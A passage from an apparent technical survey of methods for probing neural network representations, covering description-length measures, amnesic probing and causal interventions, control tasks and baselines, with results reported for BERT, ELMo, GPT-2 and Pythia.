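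Suppose d is 100 and the noisy copy is wrong 10% of the time. A learner that uses the copy and knows its error rate needs 0.47 bits per label to encode the labels, however many there are. A learner that uses the raw input needs 1 bit for each label that the earlier ones don't determine and none for the rest, so its total stops growing at 100 bits.

| Labels sent | Code with noisy copy | Code with raw input |
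|---|---|---|
| 50 | 23 bits | about 50 bits |
| 213 | 100 bits | 100 bits |
| 1,000 | 469 bits | 100 bits |

Whitney and colleagues found that two layers of ELMo switched rank as the dataset grew. With 461 labelled words, layer 0 had the shortest code for part of speech, at 885 nats against 1,009 for layer 1. With 474,838 words, layer 1 needed 52,649 nats and layer 0 needed 92,403. Dataset size may have a similar effect on what networks learn. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) found that the feature giving the shortest description of the data changes as the dataset grows, and that trained networks change which feature they rely on at about the same dataset sizes.

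As a remedy, Whitney and colleagues fix the quality of prediction instead of the number of labels. The researcher chooses a target loss ε. With L(i) as the expected loss of a probe trained on i examples, surplus description length is

SDL(ε) = Σᵢ max(0, L(i) − ε)

and the sample complexity is the smallest n for which L(n) ≤ ε. For representations A and B with a target of 0.1 bits, the surplus is 170 and 270 bits. Sending another 10,000 labels at 0.1 bits each would raise the codelengths to 1,270 and 1,370, making A and B look almost equal, but the surplus would not change.

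If a dataset is too small to reach the target, the method gives only a lower bound on the amount of data needed. This happened for all three ELMo layers with 461 words and a target of 0.1. With the full data, layer 1 needed about 238,000 words to reach the target and layer 2 needed about 475,000, while layer 0 never reached it.

Whitney and colleagues present surplus description length as bounded, but Pimentel and Cotterell object that it also grows without limit. The disagreement is about the target loss, ε. If ε equals the true conditional entropy, the probe's excess loss typically shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of training examples, and the sum of these excesses grows without limit. If ε is slightly higher, the sum stops growing once the probe's loss reaches ε.

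The choice of target can still reverse a ranking. In the parity example, the noisy copy meets a target of 0.5 bits immediately but can never meet a target of 0.1 bits, which the raw input eventually meets. Whitney and colleagues acknowledge that the measure also depends on the learning algorithm, and they suggest that researchers agree on a standard target and algorithm for each task.

In *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) replace the chosen target with the test loss that the trained model reaches, so the measure needs only a finite dataset. They want to know whether further training brings out an ability that a language model already has or teaches it a new one. If each label is random and independent of the others, the excess description length is zero on average, because nothing learned from the training labels helps predict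 new ones. It is also zero if the model predicts perfectly from the start, so the final loss is needed to tell the two cases apart.

### Epiplexity: how much there is to learn

*From Entropy to Epiplexity* applies the idea of a two-part code to whole datasets. Let X be a dataset, treated as a random variable, and consider every program P that can generate such data and compute its probability within a time limit T. The best program is

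P* = argmin { |P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)] }

where |P| is the program's length in bits. The epiplexity S_T(X) is the length of P*, and the time-bounded entropy H_T(X) is the expected number of bits it takes to encode the data with P*. Epiplexity therefore measures the regularities worth writing into a program, and time-bounded entropy measures what remains unpredictable.

A long string of fair coin flips has high time-bounded entropy but almost no epiplexity, because a very short program can assign every string the same probability. The same is true of the output of a secure pseudorandom generator, even though a short seed determines all of it, because no fast program can find the pattern. A string that alternates 0 and 1 has little of either.

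Experiments with cellular automata, rows of cells that change by a fixed local rule, show the separation between entropy and epiplexity. Language models were trained to predict a row of 64 cells after 48 steps. Rule 15 was easy to learn and scored low on both measures. The models could not predict Rule 30's output at all, so its entropy was high and its epiplexity low. They kept getting better at predicting Rule 54's patterns, and its epiplexity was high. In a dataset of small images, over 99% of the information was random when measured this way.

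The simplest estimate of epiplexity is the area between a model's loss curve and its final loss. The same calculation gives 170 bits for representation A and 270 for B. For a probe, a smaller number is better because the property is easier to learn. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* instead looks for training data with a larger number, on the grounds that a model that has learned more structure may be able to reuse it on other tasks. The estimate is a heuristic, and a more rigorous method takes two to ten times as long. *Compositional Objectives* (2026) notes that neither method provides a signal that takes little compute and can be used to train representations directly.

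Epiplexity counts structure "irrespective of its content", so a high value for a dataset doesn't show that it contains any particular property, such as part of speech. The conditional version, S_T(Z | R), for predicting labels Z from representations R, doesn't measure presence either. It is close to zero when one activation equals the label, because a very short program predicts Z perfectly, but also when R and Z are independent, because there is nothing for a longer program to learn. Only the time-bounded entropy distinguishes the two cases.

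## Present only if the network uses it

All the measures so far describe what a probe or other outside reader could learn from a representation. Suppose a network produces the four XOR clusters, but its later layers use only r₁. A nonlinear probe can decode perfectly whether the signs of r₁ and r₂ agree, but r₁ alone carries no information about agreement, so the network's output is independent of agreement. It would therefore be wrong to explain the network's behaviour by saying that it represents agreement.

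Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) show in *Probing the Probing Paradigm* that something similar happens in trained networks. They trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They trained one set of networks only on pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense could not help to tell the three answers apart, and another set on the same number of pairs with mixed tenses. They then trained probes to classify the tense of other sentences, and repeated the procedure for whether the subject was singular and for whether the object was. The table gives probe accuracy in percent, first for networks trained with the property varying, then for networks trained with it held constant. Chance is 50%.

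| Network | Tense | Number of the subject | Number of the object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of word vectors | 82.4 / 82.2 | 76.6 / 75.7 | 75.5 / 74.4 |
| Recurrent, average of states | 82.9 / 82.8 | 79.5 / 78.8 | 76.1 / 75.5 |
| Recurrent, maximum of states | 81.1 / 81.0 | 78.6 / 79.5 | 74.8 / 72.4 |
| Recurrent, last state | 80.4 / 78.4 | 81.5 / 78.9 | 72.7 / 72.8 |

The probes did almost as well on networks whose training task didn't require the property. Much of the information came from the pretrained word vectors the networks started with. When the simplest network started from random word vectors instead, the probe's accuracy on tense fell from 83.7% to 60.1%.

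This is strong evidence that a probe's success doesn't show what a task requires. It doesn't show that the networks ignored tense, because a network trained only on past-tense sentences might still respond differently to a present-tense one. To find out, a researcher has to change the activations and see whether the output changes.

### Carried, usable and used

Baker and colleagues distinguish four things people may mean when they say a system represents a feature. An internal state carries information about the feature if the state depends statistically on it. The information is useful if it is relevant to the system's goals. Its format is usable if later stages could read it, and the system uses the state if the state causally affects later processing.

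Information in neural activity may be irrelevant to the task, or useful but not in a usable format. For example, wall texture may be easy to decode from the neural activity of a rat looking for food in a maze, although texture doesn't help it find the food. An object's identity is useful, but the retina's signals don't carry it in a usable format. When a monkey judges the overall direction of a field of moving dots, many neurons carry information about the directions of individual dots. Neuroscientists think brain area MT represents motion partly because intervening on it changes the monkey's judgement. Baker and colleagues don't rank actual use above the other notions, because each suits different research questions.

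Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, draws on the philosophy of cognitive science to propose three criteria for when part of a language model represents a property. The activations must carry information about the property, the model must use that information for its task, and the activations must be able to misrepresent the property.

Harding tests whether a network uses information about a property by applying an intervention that makes probes less certain about that property but barely changes their predictions about other properties. To count as evidence of use, the output must then get worse "in an expected way". For example, if a model gives "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1% after "the man with the children", and it uses the subject's number to do so, erasing that information should move the two towards 50% each. A change to 99% "was"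 and 1% "were" would also make the prediction worse, but it wouldn't be evidence that the model had used number.

The third criterion concerns the model's mistakes. Suppose BERT rejects "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suspects that this is because it represents "waltzes" as a verb. If so, changing the activations so that probes classify "waltzes" as a noun should make BERT more likely to accept the sentence. A probe alone could show that the activations resemble those for a verb, but not that this caused the error.

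### Amnesic probing, step by step

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, put a test of use into practice with BERT. To find out whether BERT uses parts of speech to predict words, they first train a linear classifier to predict the part of speech from the last layer's vectors. They then remove the directions on which the classifier relied. If w is such a direction, scaled to length 1, the edited vector is

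r′ = r − (w · r)w

which has no component along w. They train a new classifier on the edited vectors, remove its directions too, and continue until a classifier does at most one percentage point better than always guessing the commonest label. Finally, they pass the edited vectors to BERT's word-prediction layer and measure how often it still predicts the right word.

Removing any directions can do damage, so the first control removes an equal number of random directions from the original vectors. Only damage beyond what this causes counts as evidence that the network uses the property. A second control gives the prediction layer the true labels for the property as extra input and retrains it. If accuracy recovers, the loss of the property is enough to account for the damage.

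Before any editing, BERT predicted about 94% of the words correctly. This is high because the words were in its input. All figures in the table except the number of directions are percentages.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Commonest label | Directions removed | Words right after random removal | Words right after erasure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 11.4 | 738 | 12.3 | 7.1 |
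| Part of speech, 45 tags | 89.5 | 13.2 | 585 | 56.5 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 92.3 | 31.8 | 264 | 89.7 | 61.9 |
| Type of named entity | 93.5 | 86.1 | 133 | 92.6 | 83.1 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 59.3 | 36 | 93.8 | 94.2 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 58.5 | 22 | 93.9 | 94.3 |

Erasing parts of speech did far more damage than removing random directions, and giving the labels back restored most of the accuracy. Erasing phrase boundaries did no damage, although a linear probe could find them. The kind of damage also fits Harding's requirement. When BERT had to predict hidden words from context, erasing the 12 part-of-speech tags cut its accuracy on determiners such as "the" from 82% to 17%, but on nouns only from 43% to 34%. Where the right word was a determiner, a conjunction or a punctuation mark, BERT predicted a noun or verb in 3,982 of 12,700 cases, up from 200 before the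 erasure.

Elazar and colleagues report that probe accuracy has no correlation with a property's importance for word prediction. The rank correlation was 0.085 (p = 0.871), but this is weaker evidence than it sounds, because with six properties a rank correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be significant at the 5% level. The accuracies are also hard to compare, since guessing alone gets 86% of named entities right. If we rank the properties by the probe's gain over guessing instead, the correlation with the drop in word accuracy is 0.77, which isn't significant either but hardly suggests that the two are unrelated. The phrase boundaries are better evidence, because one clear case is enough to show that a network need not use the information a probe can read.

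Even that case holds only for the last layer. When BERT had to predict hidden words, erasing phrase boundaries from the middle layers made its predictions somewhat worse. The 12 part-of-speech tags mattered most around layer 3 and in layer 12, although probes could read them accurately only towards the end of the network. So a property doesn't always matter most in the layer where it is easiest to read.

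### A probe at 99% and a test at chance

Another apparent example of unused information comes from a study of word learning. Young children learn that nouns tend to name things of a particular shape, and they apply this rule to new nouns. In *Exemplar Retrieval Without Overhypothesis Induction*, Cacioli (2026) tested whether small transformers learn the same rule from invented sentences such as "A blicket is a mundi zeppo frell thing". Each noun always appeared with the same shape word, while the words for colour and texture varied.

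For nouns from the training data, a linear probe on the sixth layer picked the right shape out of ten 99.2% of the time, compared with 11.5% when Cacioli shuffled the labels. But when the models had to choose between two shapes for a noun they had never seen, they were right about 51% of the time, where chance is 50%.

The two results are about different things, so they don't show that the models failed to use the information the probe found. For trained nouns, the models always gave the right shape a higher probability than the alternative, so the pairing did affect their output probabilities. Whether it affected which words they would write is less clear. In one of five training runs, the right shape was the most probable next word for 66% of the test items, and in the other four it never was. Whether a model counts as using the information can therefore depend on which behaviour the researcher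 measures.

The models had almost no information to use for new nouns. Training had never adjusted these nouns' embeddings, and their activations were nearly identical, with an average cosine similarity of 0.999 compared with 0.728 for trained nouns. The training data also didn't indicate which shape went with which new noun, so a learner that fully understood the rule would also have scored 50%.

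A follow-up experiment tested the rule more fairly. Cacioli put one example sentence about a new noun before the question, and the right shape rose from an average rank of 5.65 to 4.28 in the model's predictions. It rose almost as far, to 4.33, when the question was about a different new noun. The example made its shape word more likely in general, without tying it to the noun. The study therefore supports the narrower conclusion that a probe can recover memorised pairs from a network that hasn't learned the rule behind them. To show whether the network uses the pairs, Cacioli would have had to alter them in the activations.

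### What an erasure disturbs

The reliability of a test of use depends on its intervention. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated the BERT experiment for three properties and compared the original method with two that remove far fewer directions. Mean projection removes the directions that separate the average vectors of the labels, and LEACE is the method of smallest change described earlier. Each cell gives the percentage of words predicted correctly after erasing the property, followed by the percentage after removing the same number of random directions.

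| Method | Grammatical relation | Part of speech, 45 tags | Part of speech, 12 tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated classifiers | 8.7 / 4.7 | 14.6 / 4.9 | 73.0 / 90.2 |
| Mean projection | 79.5 / 94.0 | 65.4 / 93.9 | 86.9 / 94.1 |
| LEACE | 86.8 / 93.7 | 71.0 / 94.0 | 90.2 / 94.0 |

With repeated classifiers, random removal did more damage than erasure for two of the three properties, which under this test counts as no evidence that BERT uses them. The control was probably too destructive. The method removed 779 directions for grammatical relations and 765 for the 45 tags, but BERT's vectors have only 768 dimensions, so removing that many random directions leaves almost nothing. The classifiers' directions overlap, so removing them takes away less. In the version with hidden words, removing 738 of them reduced the number of dimensions by only 425.

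The other two methods, mean projection and LEACE, removed at most 45 directions. Removing that many random directions did almost no harm to accuracy, while erasing the property clearly lowered it. These results confirm that BERT uses all three properties, but the effect is much smaller than it first appeared. Erasing grammatical relations lowered accuracy by 87 percentage points in the original experiment, but by about 15 with mean projection and 7 with LEACE.

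Better methods can't fully separate one property from another, because the same activations carry many properties. If the network reads one property from r₁ and another from r₁ + r₂, setting r₁ to zero changes both readings. Properties can also be correlated in the language itself, such as a word's position in a sentence and its grammatical role. Harding accepts that in some cases there may be no fact about which of two correlated properties the activations represent.

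An intervention that changes nothing is also hard to interpret. The network may store a property in two places and need only one of them, or later layers may make up for the loss. A linear erasure may also leave the property in a form that the network can still read. When Elazar and colleagues erased the 12 tags from any of BERT's first seven layers, probes on later layers recovered most of the information, losing only 6 to 13 percentage points of accuracy.

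### Information nobody uses yet

Even a perfect test of use would cover only the network as it is now. Baker and colleagues point out that someone who adapts a trained model to a new task needs information in a usable format, whether or not the original model used it. The same is true of an eavesdropper who intercepts the activations. Even if BERT's last layer doesn't use phrase boundaries, a new output layer trained on the same vectors could use them.

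Brain–computer interfaces are a partial exception. Activity that reflects an intended movement without driving any muscle seems ideal for controlling a robotic arm. But research on macaques suggests that the patterns an interface can use are mostly well-established ones, presumably because the brain already uses them.

The requirement also ties a representation to a task. *Representation in large language models* (2025) objects that this makes claims about representation less general and so less useful as explanations. The same representation can lead to success in one algorithm and failure in another, so good performance is a poor test of whether the representation is present. This is a serious objection to a general definition of "contains", but it matters less for explaining one model's behaviour on one task, which is the purpose of Harding's criteria.

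### Causal tests depend on the permitted map

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) show in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that the dispute over how powerful a probe should be also arises, in another form, when researchers intervene on activations. They study tests that swap information instead of erasing it. The researcher hypothesizes that the network follows a certain algorithm, which computes an intermediate variable v and then uses v to compute the answer. The researcher runs the network on two inputs, which produce the representations a and b, and replaces the part of a that is supposed to hold v with the corresponding part of b. The test succeeds if the network then gives the answer that the algorithm would give with v swapped in the same way.

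Since v may be spread over many activations, the researcher first converts the representations to new coordinates with an invertible map φ, some of which are reserved for v:

r′ = φ⁻¹(φ_v(b), φ_rest(a))

Here φ_v gives the coordinates for v and φ_rest gives the others. Researchers train φ to make the swaps succeed, and most restrict it to linear maps.

Sutter and colleagues prove that if φ can be any invertible map, every algorithm for a task passes the test on every network that solves the task. The theorem assumes that there are countably many inputs, that every layer is injective and can lead to every possible output, and that the network has enough neurons in the right order to match the algorithm's steps. Since each vector then identifies its input, an unrestricted φ can be defined so that every swap produces a vector that makes the network give the answer the algorithm requires.

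In practice, φ can succeed even on networks that can't do the task. Sutter and colleagues tested Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. In their task, a text introduces two people, such as Juana and Kristi, and ends with "Kristi gave it to", so the next word should be "Juana". The hypothetical algorithm has a variable that records which of the two is the giver. With nonlinear maps, swaps succeeded 100% of the time in randomly initialized models of every size. These models can't do the task, so the trained map must have supplied the ability they lacked. The theorem doesn't cover them, since it assumes that the network solves the task.

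The choice of map also affects conclusions about where a network stores a variable. A three-layer network learned to judge whether two pairs of inputs were both equal or both unequal. With linear maps, swapping the variables for the two comparisons worked much worse in the third layer than in the first two, but with nonlinear maps it worked almost perfectly in all three.

Linear maps gave more believable results for the largest Pythia model. The model's ability to do the task began to appear around training step 3,000. The maps' success rate rose with that ability and came close to 100% only at the end of training. Sutter and colleagues lean towards the linear results but say they cannot formally justify the preference. Even linear maps sometimes succeeded more often than the model answered correctly, which suggests that they too can learn part of the task.

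Erasure tests need a similar choice. Harding requires the intervention to make the predictions of every plausible probe less certain. A probe is plausible if it could stand in for how the later layers read the property, but Harding leaves open exactly which probes qualify. A claim that a network uses a property is therefore relative to a family of maps or probes, much as V-information is relative to V.

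We can test a map on new data without settling which family of maps is right. When Sutter and colleagues tested their nonlinear maps on names that were not in the maps' training data, the swaps mostly failed. A map that captured how the model represents the giver should also have worked for new names.

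## What should a probe's score be compared with?

Tests of use take more work than probing, and most claims about what a network contains still rest on a probe's score. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, trained a logistic regression probe to name a word's part of speech from the activations of the language model GPT-2. It was right 89.6% of the time. How much that means depends on the comparison:

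| Baseline | Accuracy (%) | The probe's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing all labels equally often | 2.1 | 87.5 |
| Always giving the commonest label | 12.6 | 77.0 |
| The same probe on a GPT-2 with random weights | 38.8 | 50.7 |
| The same probe learning a random tag for each word | 48.8 | 40.8 |

### Chance and its sampling error

A probe can beat uniform guessing just by learning which labels are common. In another of Li and colleagues' tasks, the probe had to decide whether two phrases refer to the same thing. Uniform guessing gets 50% of these right, but always giving the more common answer gets 78.3%. The logistic regression probe scored 81.2%, which is 31 points above uniform guessing but only 3 above always giving the more common answer. Always guessing the most common label is the fairer baseline for accuracy, because a predictor can do it without using the representation.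 For scores in bits, the equivalent baseline is the entropy of the labels. Beating this baseline on new examples by more than the sampling error shows that the activations and the property are statistically related.

For a predictor with true accuracy p and n independent test examples, the standard error of the measured accuracy is

√(p(1 − p) / n)

With 200 examples and two equally common labels, the standard error of a probe's accuracy at chance is √(0.25 / 200), or about 3.5 percentage points. A probe must score about 56% to be significantly above chance at the 5% level. A researcher who tests 40 layers at that level will get two false positives on average if there is nothing to find. Reporting only the best layer inflates the score. If the layers' scores were independent, the best of 40 would average 57.6% by luck. The Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests,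 raises the threshold to about 61%.

Large test sets cause the opposite problem, because even tiny differences become statistically significant. The probe on Malik and colleagues' compressed language model scored 26.19% on 14,042 four-way questions, where uniform guessing gets 25%. The standard error is 0.37 points, so the score is more than three standard errors above 25%. Sampling error is unlikely to explain the difference, but a slight imbalance in how often each of the four answers is correct could.

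In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond, because it tested many regions without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports a similar result for a BERT with random weights. The paper tested whether the main directions of variation in each layer correlated with the sentiment of 300 sentences from film reviews, and some of the correlations were significant at the 5% level. They were weak enough that they should no longer be significant after a correction for multiple tests.

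### Shuffled labels

Another way to find the chance level is to shuffle the labels among the examples and retrain the probe. Repeating the whole analysis many times this way, including the choice of the best layer, shows how high a score it produces when there is nothing to find. Shuffling also gives the right chance level when that level is hard to calculate. In *Refit the Probe* (2026), one task had six possible labels, so uniform guessing would score 16.7%, but guessing from position in the sequence alone would score 17.7%. Probes trained on shuffled labels averaged between 17.5% and 17.9%.

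Comparing a probe's score with its score on shuffled labels shows no more than comparing it with chance. *Knowing Before Answering* (2026) probed 13 language models for a three-way label describing the evidence they had been given. Accuracy was 69% to 91% with the real labels and averaged 33.2% with shuffled ones. The paper takes this as a sign that the probe wasn't just separating arbitrary classes. But no probe can predict randomly assigned labels on new examples better than chance, so the shuffled score would have been about 33% even if the real score came entirely from a shortcut.

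*Have I Seen Enough?* (2026), which probed video models for whether they had seen enough of a video to answer a question, warns against relying on controls whose results are guaranteed. At the final position, the input layer holds the same token for every example, so a probe there always scores exactly 0.5. Baselines are more informative when they use signals that might predict the label, such as the time elapsed in the video. A probe given only brightness, contrast and motion scored 0.58 to 0.66, and even the weakest model beat its own baseline of this kind by 0.16. For text, *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) similarly used a baseline that predicts the labels from sequences of three to five characters.

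### An untrained network

A probe on an untrained network can score far above chance, as we would expect from the random-features theorem. In *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, Zhang and Bowman (2018) found that the size of this effect depends on how much data the probe is trained on. They probed recurrent networks for parts of speech and for supertags, a set of 1,327 labels that describe how a word combines with its neighbours. The table gives the percentage accuracy of three predictors: one that always gives a word its most common tag, a probe on the first layer of an untrained network, and the same kind of probe on a language model trained on 63 million sentences.

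| Share of the probe's training data | Part of speech: word alone / untrained / trained | Supertag: word alone / untrained / trained |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 89.9 / 93.7 / 96.7 | 71.6 / 85.4 / 93.0 |
| 10% | 88.6 / 90.5 / 96.0 | 68.3 / 77.0 / 90.1 |
| 1% | 81.8 / 74.5 / 94.8 | 62.3 / 60.9 / 83.9 |

With all the training data, the untrained network was only 3 points behind on parts of speech. With 1% of the data, it was 20 points behind and did worse than the predictor that uses only the word. Zhang and Bowman suspected that a probe with enough data was memorising combinations of neighbouring words and the tags that go with them. To check, they trained probes to identify the neighbouring words, and these did better on untrained networks than on any trained one. So the untrained vectors keep the context, but a probe needs many examples to use it, which is also why these vectors have longer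 codelengths.

A higher score on the trained network than on an untrained one therefore shows that training made the property easier for this probe to read. A lower score doesn't show that the trained network lacks the property, because training can also make a property harder to read. One of their networks was trained on 63 million sentences to reproduce its input. A probe on its second layer got 70.2% of parts of speech right, compared with 90.5% for a probe on the second layer of an untrained network.

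*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends routinely testing results against a randomised network, and lists variations such as resetting only one block of layers or using a partly trained network. The best comparison depends on the claim. For a claim about unlearning, for example, it is a model retrained without the data to be forgotten.

### Random tags for each word

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, keep the trained network and change the task. Their control task, which Voita and Titov later used with codelength, gives each word a fixed random tag, so "dog" might always count as an adverb. The tags are drawn with the same frequencies as the real ones. Unlike shuffled labels, these tags can be learned, because a probe that identifies a word from its vector can memorise the word's tag and predict it in a new sentence. The best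 possible accuracy is the share of test words that also occur in the training data, plus whatever guessing achieves on the rest.

Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. These are the results for 45 part-of-speech tags and the first layer of ELMo that uses context, in percent:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
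| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units, with dropout | 97.5 | 93.4 | 4.1 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The hidden layer of 1,000 units added 0.1 points of accuracy on the real tags and 21.6 on the random ones. Dropout, a common way to limit a probe by switching off units at random during training, didn't help. Cutting the hidden layer to 10 units helped, and it barely lowered accuracy on the real tags. Hewitt and Liang conclude that the probes researchers usually train are much larger than they need to be.

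Selectivity can change which layer looks best. The table compares linear probes on ELMo's two contextual layers and on an untrained network that takes the same word vectors as input. The random-tag column is the difference between the other two columns.

| Representation | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
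| ELMo, layer 2 | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |

The probe on layer 1 is 0.6 points more accurate, but the probe on layer 2 is 5.4 points more selective because it did 6 points worse on the random tags. Hewitt and Liang suggest that a word's identity is easier to read from layer 1, which is closer to the input, and that the probe there uses the word's identity to work out its part of speech. The probe on layer 2 would then have to rely more on something the network computed from context. This would also explain why layer 2 barely beats the untrained network on accuracy but clearly beats it on selectivity.

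However, a selectivity of zero has no special meaning, because the control task may be easier or harder than the real one. When the real task was to find the word that each word depends on grammatically, the control had only three rules: a word attaches to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last. A probe with one hidden layer scored 92.3% on the real task and 93.0% on the control, a selectivity of −0.7, but a score of 92.3% is hardly evidence that ELMo lacks syntax.

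### The case against control tasks

Pimentel and colleagues object that the best possible performer on a control task is a lookup table, which returns the tag a word had in training and guesses the most common tag for any other word. Choosing probes for high selectivity therefore means choosing probes that are bad at memorising. They ask why memorising should count against a probe when learning a language involves memorising its words. They also find the control task unnatural because it removes ambiguity. In English, "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it has only one tag. More fundamentally, they argue that it is a false dichotomy to distinguish between a probe learning the task and a representation encoding the linguistic structure.

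Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, defend the distinction using the identity that Pimentel and colleagues use to derive their lower bound. A probe's cross-entropy can be low because the mutual information is high, which Zhu and Rudzicz interpret as a rich representation, or because the probe's error D is low, which they interpret as the probe having learned the task. This doesn't refute the objection, because even when D is zero, the cross-entropy cannot fall below H(Z | R), so a probe never predicts more than the representation allows.

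The identity supports a better reply. If the sentence can be identified from every layer, I(Z;R) is the same for all of them, so any difference between two layers' scores comes from D and reflects how easily a probe learns to read each layer. A probe that memorises a tag for each word does equally well on any vectors from which it can recognise the words, whether or not training has organised those vectors by part of speech. Memorising is useful for tagging text, but it hides the differences between representations that probing is supposed to reveal. Pimentel and colleagues partly accept this when they recommend studying ease of extraction. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) say more bluntly in *Conditional probing* that "estimating mutual information is not the goal of probing."

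This reply gives a reason to correct for memorisation, but not to do it by subtracting control accuracy. That subtraction makes sense if the probe memorises as much on the real task as on the random one. But a probe that can memorise may not have memorised the real tags, because they follow simpler rules.

Zhu and Rudzicz also argue that selectivity and the estimated gain over a baseline such as fastText are nearly equivalent when both are measured in bits. Their proof assumes that the control labels are independent of the representation. In Hewitt and Liang's design they are not, because a vector that identifies the word also determines its random tag. This is how a probe could get 92.8% of the random tags right. Across more than 10,000 probe settings in three languages, the rank correlation between the two criteria was 0.09 to 0.16. That is low for two measures that are supposed to be nearly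 equivalent, though Zhu and Rudzicz call the agreement high because accuracy and cross-entropy correlate about as weakly with each other.

### Two controls, opposite verdicts

Li and colleagues found that their method looked the most selective of three when compared with an untrained network, but the least selective when compared with a control task. They put a sequence of trainable vectors in front of a question written as text, and GPT-2 predicts the label as its next token. Training adjusts only those vectors, and there is no separate probe. The table shows percent accuracy at labeling parts of speech.

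| Method | Trained GPT-2 | Untrained GPT-2 | Random tags, trained GPT-2 | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 94.3 | 13.1 | 74.5 | 19.8 |
| Probe with hidden layers | 94.0 | 47.9 | 69.6 | 24.4 |
| Logistic regression | 89.6 | 38.8 | 48.8 | 40.8 |

On the untrained network, prompting did hardly better than always guessing the most common label, which suggests that prompting learns little of the task by itself. But it learned random tags better than the other two did, so it had the lowest selectivity.

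To explain this, they repeated the control task on the untrained network. Accuracy fell to 7.7% for prompting, 45.7% for the probe with hidden layers and 35.8% for logistic regression. The score on random tags therefore depends heavily on the representation, although it is supposed to measure only what the probe can learn. When a network makes words easy to recognise, any probe that can memorise also learns their random tags more easily, which lowers its selectivity.

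The untrained baseline isn't a clean test of prompting either. The trainable vectors act through all of GPT-2's layers, and if those layers compute nothing useful, the vectors may be unable to steer them. Li and colleagues similarly suggest that noise in the untrained network hinders learning. A low score with an untrained network shows that prompting needs a trained one, but prompting may still learn something when it has one.

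### What a layer adds to its input

The input layer is a useful baseline for measuring what a network adds to the words it receives. The usual approach is to subtract the score of a probe on the input layer from the score of a probe on the layer being studied, but the result can be misleading if the two layers contain different parts of the property. Suppose the word alone gives the right tag 90% of the time, and a layer identifies the tag in exactly the remaining 10% of cases. If a probe on that layer guesses right in a fifth of the other cases, it scores 10% + 18% = 28%. Subtracting gives −62 points, even though the layer identifies the tag in every case where the word alone does not.

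Hewitt and colleagues avoid this by giving the baseline B to both probes:

conditional score = score of [B; R] − score of [B; 0]

Here [B; R] is the two vectors joined end to end, and 0 is a vector of zeros that takes the place of R. In the example, the first probe can reach 100% and the second 90%, so the layer adds 10 points. Measured in bits, the difference is an estimate of conditional V-information:

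I_V(R → Z | B) = H_V(Z | B) − H_V(Z | B, R)

If the probe could compute any function, the two methods would agree whenever R determines B, because the joined vector would contain no more information than R alone. They differ for a linear probe because a deep layer may encode the word's identity in a form that the probe can't use.

They applied both methods to ELMo with linear probes, using the layer that ignores context as the baseline. The table shows how many bits layers 1 and 2 add to that baseline.

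| Property | Subtraction: layer 1 / layer 2 | Conditional: layer 1 / layer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, 17 tags | 0.20 / 0.16 | 0.22 / 0.20 |
| Part of speech, detailed English tags | 0.20 / 0.16 | 0.21 / 0.20 |
| Grammatical relation | 0.99 / 0.81 | 1.00 / 0.87 |
| Type of named entity | 0.24 / 0.23 | 0.25 / 0.24 |
| Sentiment | 0.18 / 0.13 | 0.17 / 0.13 |

In theory, the conditional value is always at least as large as the other, because a reader with both vectors can ignore B. The one exception, for sentiment in layer 1, must come from rounding or imperfect training.

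This partly settles the dispute over ELMo's layers. Much of layer 1's lead on parts of speech comes from information already in the input, as Hewitt and Liang suspected. But layer 1 is still slightly ahead when both probes are given the word, so this doesn't support the reversed ranking that selectivity gives. In the 12-layer model RoBERTa, subtraction made part-of-speech information appear to fade in the later layers. Conditional probing showed that only the part available from the input fades, while the part that depends on context lasts into much deeper layers.

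### Separating position from content

Researchers still use control tasks, and now adapt them to whatever a probe could exploit in their data. In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) track 12 properties during the training of two language models and use selectivity to measure how readable each one is. For properties of word pairs, they assign the random label to the pair instead of the single word.

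Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, had to control for position. They had two language models reason step by step through 9,120 questions and stored the activation vectors at every token of the reasoning. They then inserted each vector into a run where the model had to answer immediately, and labelled the vector by whether the model answered correctly. They trained a linear probe to predict this label from the vector.

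Vectors from early in the reasoning produce the right answer more often than later ones. A probe could therefore score well by detecting only a vector's position in the reasoning. Mehrafarin and Konstas trained the same kind of probe on two control tasks. The origin control gives all vectors at each position the same random label, so a probe can solve it only by identifying positions. The within-position control shuffles the real labels among the vectors at each position. This preserves each position's success rate, and a probe can do no better than predict that rate. Scores are AUROC, where 0.5 is chance, averaged over 25 tasks.

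| Model | Real labels | Origin control | Within-position control |
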